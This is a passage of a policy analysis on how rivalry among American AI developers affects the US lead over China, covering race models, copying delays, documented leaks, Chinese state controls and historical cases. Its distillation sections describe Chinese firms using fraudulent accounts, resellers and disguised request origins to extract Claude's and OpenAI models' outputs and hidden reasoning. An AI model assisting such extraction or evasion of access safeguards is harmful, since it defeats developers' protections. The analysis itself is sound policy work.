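Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the threshold is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The threshold would be 0.25% under a rule that bound all the developers.

The size of this effect depends on how risk is assumed to change as developers are added. Gan's main version holds the industry's total risk fixed for a given pace, so each developer's share shrinks as more join. If each developer adds a fixed amount of risk instead, the pressure to hurry does not necessarily keep growing beyond three developers, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The second version is closer to leaks of separate secrets, because each new developer brings its own employees and servers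 without making the others safer.

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers, because the others slow down only partly. The same is probably true of security, because a firm that slows down to protect its secrets can't stop a rival from leaking similar ones.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set if all of them published their discoveries at once, since none could get ahead. But Gan acknowledges that foreign developers could read the discoveries too. Publication would end the race between American companies but give away much of the lead over China.

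### How rivalry affects the speed of invention

Rivalry can also lengthen a lead, because a company that fears losing first place has more reason to hurry. In Gan's calibration, if two developers race, AI takes 28 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months if three race and 15 months if four do. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

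Rivalry probably speeds up AI development while rewards remain large, but the economics of innovation gives reasons to doubt that more companies always mean faster progress. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) reviews a tradition going back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that companies need some monopoly profit to make invention worthwhile. If rivals can copy an idea at once, its inventor earns little from it and may invest less in the next one. But a monopolist has less reason to replace a product that already sells well. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that a company may delay a product so that it can learn from experiments done at its rivals' expense.

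Bostrom points out that copying takes time and effort, so an inventor can have a temporary monopoly even after publishing an idea. Companies also do research so that they can understand and use other people's discoveries. Some own assets that a new idea makes more valuable. For example, a developer with huge data centers can profit from a better training method even after its competitors learn it.

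If American developers can easily copy one another, they will also stay close together. Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months after the rest of an AI is finished. In a close race, a developer that stopped to do this work might lose first place.

### The copying delay

Faster invention does not lengthen a lead in months if the follower only copies. With A(t) and F(t) again standing for the leader's and the follower's capability, suppose that the follower always has what the leader had d months earlier, so F(t) = A(t − d). The lead in months, L, still satisfies F(t + L) = A(t), and substituting the first equation into the second gives

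A(t + L − d) = A(t)

As long as the leader keeps improving, at whatever speed, this can be true only if the lead, L, equals the copying delay, d.

The gap in capability does depend on speed. If the leader gains r points a month, the gap is r × d points, where d is the delay in months. With an illustrative delay of four months, rivalry that tripled the leader's pace from one point a month to three would widen the gap from four points to 12, but the lead would still be four months.

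This may partly explain why the Chinese lag has not grown steadily, even though progress on Epoch AI's scale sped up after September 2024. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese researchers made similar advances independently.

A larger capability gap can be valuable even if the time gap stays the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a follower using seven-month-old methods needs about 1.8 times as much computing power as the leader. If rivalry doubled the pace of improvement, the follower would need 3.4 times as much. That would be a serious handicap for a country short of advanced chips.

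If the follower does its own research and cannot copy, the leader's speed affects the lead in months. Suppose the leader is six points ahead and both sides gain one point a month. If rivalry raises the leader's pace to 1.5 points a month while the follower's stays the same, the lead grows from six months to 12 after a year. Real followers both copy and do their own research, so the lead in anything they can copy is no longer than the copying delay.

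Rivalry can also shorten the copying delay. A company that wants to distill a model usually has to wait until customers can use it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that developers increasingly keep internal models well ahead of their public ones. If a developer holds a model back for two months and a foreign firm then needs four to copy it, the lead over that firm is six months. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. If competition forces the developer to release immediately, the lead falls to four months without any theft.

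Secrecy protects a company's lead from customers who would copy its model, but spies can still steal the model before its release. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer gap between internal progress and public release makes cheating on such an agreement more attractive, because a company can get further ahead before its rival notices.

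### One large target

The invented example also shows when merging the three firms into one project would reduce the expected loss from leaks. The three separate firms lose an expected 1.2 months of lead a year to leaks. A leak from a merged project at the front would cut the lead from 7 months to 1, so the merged project would have a lower expected loss only if its annual risk of a leak were below 20%, which is twice the risk at any one of the three firms.

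Forethought warns that attacks on a single project might also come earlier and be harder to stop. China has the resources and motive to keep trying, so a merger might do more to keep models from terrorists and smaller states than from China. Barnett and Scher are more optimistic about the lead. They argue that centralization could speed up the American project and extend its advantage, although they consider such a race too dangerous to pursue. If China mainly copies American models, the extra speed would widen the capability gap, but only better security or slower releases would add months to the lead.

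### When rivalry shortens or lengthens the lead

Rivalry is most likely to shorten the lead when the follower is good at copying and several companies near the frontier hold the same secrets. It shortens the lead more if each company protects those secrets on its own, hires staff from the others and releases models as soon as they are ready.

Rivalry is most likely to lengthen the lead when the follower depends on its own research and the companies pursue different methods under a common security standard. It does little harm if the weaker companies are far behind. Based on scores from mid-August 2026, for example, Moonshot would have gained little overall by copying Google's best public model, but copying OpenAI's or Anthropic's would have removed most of the lead.

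In the invented example, the presence of B and C reduces the country's lead by an expected 0.6 months a year through leaks. If F relies on its own research except when something leaks, competition offsets that loss once it speeds A up by roughly 5%, since 5% of 12 months is 0.6 months. If F can keep copying whatever A does, no increase in A's speed will offset the loss.

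## Recorded leaks and the part that rivalry played in them

Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American models, and in 2022 and 2023 an engineer copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's secrets while planning a new career in China. Most such leaks would probably have happened even if the United States had a single national developer instead of competing companies.

Selling a model to the public gives others a chance to copy it, whether or not the seller has competitors, and a company with poor security can lose secrets even if it sells nothing. Rivalry is to blame only when a company leaks something because it is competing with another American company, for instance by releasing a model early to beat it. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask whether a single national developer with the same customers and the same security would have avoided the leak.

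| Route | Best-documented case | Would a single developer have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 16 million exchanges with Claude | Probably not, if it sold to the public |
| Theft by insiders | Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files | Probably not |
| Staff changing employers | Senior researchers who left for ByteDance and Tencent | Unclear; it might have lost more people |
| Open weights | Meta's Llama models | Probably |
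| Early release | OpenAI's first reasoning model | It might have delayed the leak |
| Chips and cloud capacity | Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent abroad | No |

### Distillation through customer accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. The developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

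OpenAI complained to the House committee on China that same month. According to The News, it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees evade its access restrictions by hiding where their requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, as Mahmood, a policy researcher, told the committee in April.

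A fairly small number of answers from one AI model can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because it let developers use the answer to one expensive question repeatedly.

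Rivalry may have made the copying easier, though a single American developer that sold its model to millions of people would also have been exposed to copying through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic found that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for schools, security researchers and start-ups. Companies court these customers partly because a competitor might otherwise get them, which gives them a reason to keep the checks light. A copier that one American developer blocks can also try another.

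A state project that sold nothing could have prevented this kind of copying. But American hospitals and factories would have gone without the model, and the project would have needed public money to replace the lost sales.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

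Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. By then Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

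Anthropic's own numbers give some support to the doubters. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February report but never had the best Chinese model in the first seven months of 2026, while DeepSeek, with less than 1% of the exchanges, did. This is only rough evidence, because the count leaves out answers from OpenAI's and Google's models, and a few thousand well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones.

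The White House acknowledged in an April memorandum that distillation cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Copiers also cannot copy answers that a model refuses to give. That may partly explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much worse in tests of cyberattack ability than in general tests, though Moonshot may simply have put less work into that field.

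The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American developers made it harder. The company missed its November date for releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power put that date in doubt too. On this account, the safeguards delayed the company by a month or two at most. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older model and says can match others about three times its size. If that is right, better engineering can make up for some of the answers it can no longer collect from American models.

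Distillation probably explains part of the narrow gap, especially in coding and tool use, but the public evidence does not support calling it the main cause. If Chinese progress comes mainly from copying, American developers have a stronger case for export controls and investors have less reason to fear cheap Chinese competitors. Chinese companies have an interest in crediting the progress to their own work.

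### The government's response to distillation

Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, so officials have had little to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, but only through customer contracts, which are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that used a false name.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies that copy American models and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the White House memorandum, released the next day, the administration promised to encourage developers to share more information and to help them detect copying, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats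 to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

American officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, Reuters reported. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

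*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any company to its trade blacklist over the distillation allegations. Anthropic, meanwhile, had changed its product to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Most of the work of stopping distillation has therefore fallen to the developers, who control the accounts and see the traffic. For this part of the retention test, the state depends on companies that it can advise but has not so far compelled to act.

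### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

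In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

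The theft convictions stood. Ding could have received up to ten years on each count, but Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

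Probably no one in China gained much from the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has reason to say this, but the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. The files could have helped a company build data centers, but they did not contain model weights or training instructions.

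Poor security explains the Google case better than rivalry does. An employee sent secrets to a private account for about eleven months and was still at Google eight months later. He wanted to run a company in China, and he could have wanted the same if he had worked at a national laboratory. Strict government vetting might have kept him out, but officials can require it at several companies as well as at one.

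Rivalry helped create the secrets that were stolen and gave Google a commercial reason to guard them. Reuters reported that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Rivalry also limited the loss, because Ding could copy Google's designs but not Amazon's or Microsoft's. An engineer at a merged project might have been able to reach all three.

### Researchers who change employers

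An engineer who takes only experience to a new employer usually breaks no law, and California voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. American developers used this freedom to recruit from one another in 2025. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

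In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok model before starting a job at OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation.

Moves like these come directly from rivalry, since a single developer would have no American competitor to lose its people to. The knowledge stays in the United States, so they are not yet leakage, but they increase the number of companies that hold each secret and so the chance that one of them will leak it. The lawsuits can reduce that chance, because a company that checks whether departing staff have copied its files for a competitor in San Francisco may also catch someone who is copying them for a company in Shanghai.

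Some senior researchers have gone to China. Yonghui Wu, a vice president at Google DeepMind, left in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. Shunyu Yao, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. Neither move was a theft, and outsiders cannot tell how much either man's knowledge was worth. But neither ByteDance nor Tencent had the best Chinese model during the first seven months of 2026, so hiring an experienced leader did not quickly give either company the lead, and Meta's expensive hiring had a similar result.

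Competition for staff probably also keeps people in the United States. It raises pay, which makes American researchers more expensive for Chinese companies to hire, and it gives researchers who fall out with one employer another to join. Another researcher named Shunyu Yao left Anthropic in 2025, partly because he objected to its statements about China, and joined Google DeepMind. With only one frontier developer in the country, he would have had to look abroad for a comparable job or leave the field.

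### Open weights as a competitive strategy

Giving a model away can make sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere while its competitors depend on selling theirs. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that the releases did not undercut Meta's revenue, as they would for companies that sell access to closed models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. Whatever his main aim, a good free model made it harder for OpenAI and others to charge for theirs.

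Chinese developers could download Llama like anyone else. DeepSeek's first large language model, which it described in a January 2024 paper, largely followed Llama's design. In another paper that year, researchers from institutions linked to the Chinese military described adapting an early Llama model for intelligence work.

Among the recorded leaks, the release of Llama is the clearest case in which rivalry was the cause. A single national developer would probably not have released the model, because doing so would have lost it sales and there would have been no American competitor to undercut.

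The damage to the lead was limited because Llama was not the best American model. Chinese developers have since caught up with Meta, whose best public model was level with DeepSeek's in August 2026. By then Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models of their own.

Competition with China can lead to the same decision. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Altman said one reason was the prospect of the world building on Chinese open models. A single national developer would have faced that pressure too. The US government also wants open American models to compete with Chinese ones, according to Zhou, so it may count some of these releases as policy successes even though they make the weights available to everyone.

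### Releases that show what is possible

A developer can help rivals catch up just by showing that something works. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's results improved with more training and with more computation when answering, but it did not explain the training method in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with the weights and a paper on its training.

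Knowing that the approach worked must have saved DeepSeek some false starts, but it is hard to say how many. Mahmood attributes R1 to distillation, and DeepSeek's researchers also made advances of their own. All three factors could have contributed, but the four-month gap between o1 and R1 does not show how much each did. DeepSeek may also have started its work before o1 came out.

A company that is ready to copy a rival's product can begin almost as soon as it goes on sale. MiniMax was still collecting answers from one version of Claude when Anthropic released a new one. Anthropic found that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

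A single developer would also have had to release its models eventually to earn money from them. Rivalry mainly affects the timing, since it can push a company to release a model sooner and give copiers an earlier start. But competition does not always force an immediate release, as the leading American developers held some models back for weeks or months in 2026.

### Chips and rented computing power

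The companies that make and rent out chips have different interests from those that train models. Anthropic supports export controls, which protect national security and also limit its Chinese competitors' computing power. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, whoever ends up using it. The government's interest is mixed. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

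Chinese developers can also rent capacity on American chips in other countries instead of importing the chips. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. Others have allegedly brought hardware into China illegally. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

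On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use overseas. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected the interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all its overseas capacity. A 12-month interval would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, and on that measure alone the company would fall another three months behind. Other Chinese developers could not easily fill the gap if they also lost their overseas capacity.

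That is a larger effect than the month or two by which safeguards against distillation may have delayed Z.ai. Both figures come from anonymous sources and Moonshot's is a prediction, but they suggest that chips have done more than distillation to keep Chinese developers close. Anthropic argues that a company needs advanced chips to distill a model on a large scale, so an export rule can limit both access to chips and distillation.

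Rivalry between American developers did not cause this leakage. A single national developer would still have bought its chips from companies with customers worldwide, and Nvidia might have tried even harder to sell abroad with only one large AI developer to sell to at home. Competing American developers have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, which leaves less of it for anyone else. After the new rule, data centers in Asia began looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

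### Secrecy and shared warnings

Competition has also made developers more secretive. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition as one reason. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its commercial position. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers partly to keep a competitive advantage.

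This secrecy is aimed at American competitors, but it also hinders foreign ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to reveal or recreate its reasoning, which they would not have needed to do if Anthropic had shown that reasoning to every customer. A single developer with no competitors at home would have had less commercial reason to hide such things, although the government might have ordered it to.

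The companies do share information about copiers. Anthropic passes technical warning signs to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and companies that had seen the same copiers on their own systems helped it confirm who was behind some of the copying campaigns. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, American developers have also worked together against unauthorized distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The White House has promised to share intelligence with the three leading developers.

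Rival AI companies have reason to warn each other about false accounts, even if competing firms in general may spend too little on shared defenses. Such a warning reveals little about how a company trains its models, and a cheap Chinese copy of Claude takes customers from OpenAI as well as from Anthropic. The companies have less reason to share details of their own security failures, which competitors could use to win customers.

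The companies were also slow to cooperate. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out in January 2025, but Anthropic did not publish its evidence until February 2026. Resellers spread their traffic across several platforms, so each company saw only part of it. A single developer would have had more of the records in one place from the start, but no other developer's evidence to check them against.

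## Comparison cases: China today and four earlier technologies

China's best AI models also come from private companies that compete with one another, so Beijing faces much the same problem as Washington. Beijing has more power over its developers, and in 2026 it used that power to keep engineers, start-ups and technology in the country. But it still lets developers publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. The US government has dealt with privately held technology before, in radio, transistors and satellites. The atomic bomb was different because the government owned the program and could offer to give it up.

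### How Beijing influences its AI companies

The Chinese government can get much of what it wants from a developer without owning it. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and predicts formal nationalization only as a last resort, for example in a crisis over Taiwan or if an indispensable company defied the state.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has the most direct power over models. It licenses AI services for the domestic market, polices the data that companies send abroad and can order companies to withdraw a product (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). It can do all of this without going to court. An American developer needs no license to release a model.

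The Communist Party also has less formal channels. Many private companies have party committees, and leaders can summon founders. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A state-backed investor also holds 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and can appoint one of its directors, an arrangement much like the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel.

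The Chinese government also has influence over AI developers through computing power. State-owned companies are building large data centers, and the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease capacity, according to The Cairo Review. Officials can therefore help a cooperative developer get computing power, which it badly needs. They also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

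### Limits on travel and foreign takeovers

Since early 2026 Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children also need permission, even for short trips, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reported that broader rules, which took effect on September 15, let officials stop people from leaving on suspicion of breaking technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security.

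Washington has nothing comparable, since it generally can't stop a researcher from flying to Beijing to take a job.

Beijing has also stopped an American company from keeping a start-up it had bought. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports on its own. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and in August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent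 again.

Beijing reversed a deal between a company in California and one in Singapore. Meta probably complied because it earns a lot of money from Chinese advertisers. But Meta had owned Manus for more than seven months by then, and a government can undo a sale more easily than it can undo what engineers learned in the meantime.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

In the summer Chinese officials considered much tighter limits. They met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also talked about treating any leak of a company's AI technology as a national-security offense and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups.

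On October 16 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), followed with a milder proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until November 15. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

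Chan (2026) reported in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would restrict models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max are above that size. But size is a crude measure of capability if Z.ai is right about how well GLM-5.4 performs for its size.

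The limits have equally important exemptions. 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or their own software. Installing the model on servers abroad would normally require a license. A company that wanted to publish its technology openly would get a license almost automatically, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

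The Chinese draft treats moving the technology abroad as an export, but not answering a foreigner's prompt. American lawyers disagree about whether answering such a prompt is an export. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took nearly the opposite approach, cutting off foreigners' access although the weights had not left Anthropic. The Chinese draft would also bind every exporter at once, whereas the American order was a letter to one company.

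But the draft would do little to keep models from foreigners as long as officials approve almost every open release. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that most Chinese developers publish their weights. For now, officials would mainly learn what is leaving the country and have a chance to refuse later. The ministry consulted leading companies beforehand, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). That may help explain why the plan became milder after July, and it suggests that Chinese developers can bargain with their government too.

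### Customer data sent to Claude

Rivalry between firms has complicated the question in China as well. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. It counted about 190 million exchanges between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributed more than 151 million of these to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and more than 12 million, made within 14 days, to DeepSeek. Each developer had a commercial reason to do this, because distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could help it get ahead of its competitors.

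To Beijing, these companies were sending Chinese users' data to an American rival. The internet regulator summoned all seven and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. By late September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty. The investigation began only after an American company published the evidence, so the regulator, despite its wide powers, apparently lacked a clear view of what Chinese developers were doing.

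### The case against heavier control

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington but cannot compel excellent research. Chinese developers depend on top engineers, contact with foreign researchers, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs.

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 supports this. The Financial Times reported that August that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, after its R1 model became famous, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training failed repeatedly, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the new model came out late. American export controls were partly responsible, since China would have had less reason to promote Huawei's chips if Nvidia's best ones had been freely available.

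Travel limits could do slower damage. An ambitious young researcher who expects to lose the right to travel may leave China before becoming important enough for officials to notice. That would defeat the purpose of the limits, but the effect on China's AI models would take years to appear.

The record so far does not show that control has held China back much. Its developers remained within four to nine months of the American frontier in 2026 while the restrictions grew. Industry-wide rules are riskier than a mistake with one company because they would slow every company at once.

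### Beijing and Washington on the five tests

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Better models, but a developer can refuse some uses | Developers have little room to refuse, but their models are months behind |
| Exclusion | Blocked foreigners from two models for 18 days | Has broader rules in draft, but most developers publish their weights |
| Direction | Relies mostly on persuasion | Licenses services and influences the choice of chips |
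| Transfer | Needs a willing developer | Can put heavy pressure on a developer to serve a partner |
| Retention | Cannot keep researchers from leaving | Limits travel and foreign takeovers, but allows open weights |

Beijing does better on direction, on retaining people and probably on transfer, but worse on retaining models. The commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse to take part.

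Government use of the models is harder to judge. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese developers work closely with the military, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But the Chinese military may not need the developers' help, because so many of their models are open-weight.

Whether better American models outweigh the Chinese government's easier access to models depends on how long each government takes to put a model to use. The American government's lead is the national lead minus the extra time it needs compared with the Chinese government. If the United States leads by seven months and the Chinese government has no delay, a three-month American delay leaves the American government four months ahead, while a nine-month delay leaves it two months behind. A long dispute with a single company could therefore put the American government behind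 the Chinese government, unless another company had an equally good model to offer.

### Radio and the founding of RCA

No single company held the lead in radio at the end of the First World War. General Electric (GE) made the best long-distance transmitter, the Alexanderson alternator. AT&T owned important patents on vacuum tubes. The British Marconi company dominated commercial radio, including in the United States, where it had a subsidiary. In early 1919 Marconi offered to buy many alternators if GE gave it exclusive rights to them.

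The US Navy worried that Britain, which already controlled much of the world's undersea telegraph network, would control radio too. The Navy had run American radio stations during the war and wanted to keep them, but Congress would not agree. The Navy had no clear legal power to block GE's sale, so in April 1919 two officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked GE not to go ahead.

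GE gave up the order and, that October, founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) with the Navy's approval. RCA took over Marconi's American subsidiary. Foreigners could hold no more than 20% of RCA's stock, and a government representative could attend its board meetings.

Patents were a bigger obstacle than the British, because a good radio needed inventions that belonged to several companies, each of which could block the others. In 1920 and 1921 GE and RCA agreed to share patents with AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to manage its banana ships. The agreements ended the blocking by creating a near-monopoly. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and two years later GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their stakes in RCA.

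The United States ended up with a strong radio industry under American control but did not keep the technology to itself. RCA soon exchanged patent rights with British Marconi, and the two divided the world into territories. Within a few years, vacuum-tube transmitters had made the alternator obsolete.

The Navy's success with GE shows that a polite request can work when a company values the government's goodwill more than a sale. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, after officials asked for it, looks similar. But GE had to refuse only one buyer, for a machine that few others could have built, and rivals who read its patents still needed permission to use them. An AI developer has to watch millions of customers, and an American court can do little about a company in Beijing that copies a model.

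### The transistor licenses

Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in December 1947. It showed the device to the armed forces, which chose not to classify it, and announced it publicly the following June.

The government instead influenced what happened to the transistor through antitrust law. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The accusation of monopoly gave AT&T a good reason to be generous with its patents. AT&T also expected to benefit from other people's improvements, since it needed better components for its telephone network.

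AT&T offered transistor licenses for an advance payment of $25,000 against royalties. In April 1952, engineers from about 40 companies, some of them foreign, attended a course on making transistors and visited a Western Electric factory. Under the 1956 antitrust settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents to most American companies free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telephones.

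The Japanese company that became Sony licensed the transistor in 1953. It still had to work out much of the manufacturing itself, and it sold its first transistor radio in August 1955, ten months after the first American one went on sale. Japanese companies soon took much of the market for small radios.

Yet the United States led in the more advanced business of making chips until the 1980s. Texas Instruments, one of the licensees, made the first commercial silicon transistor and helped invent the integrated circuit. The armed forces bought early chips at high prices, which gave American companies the money and experience to improve them. The national lead lasted about three decades, although AT&T's lead over its American competitors shrank quickly.

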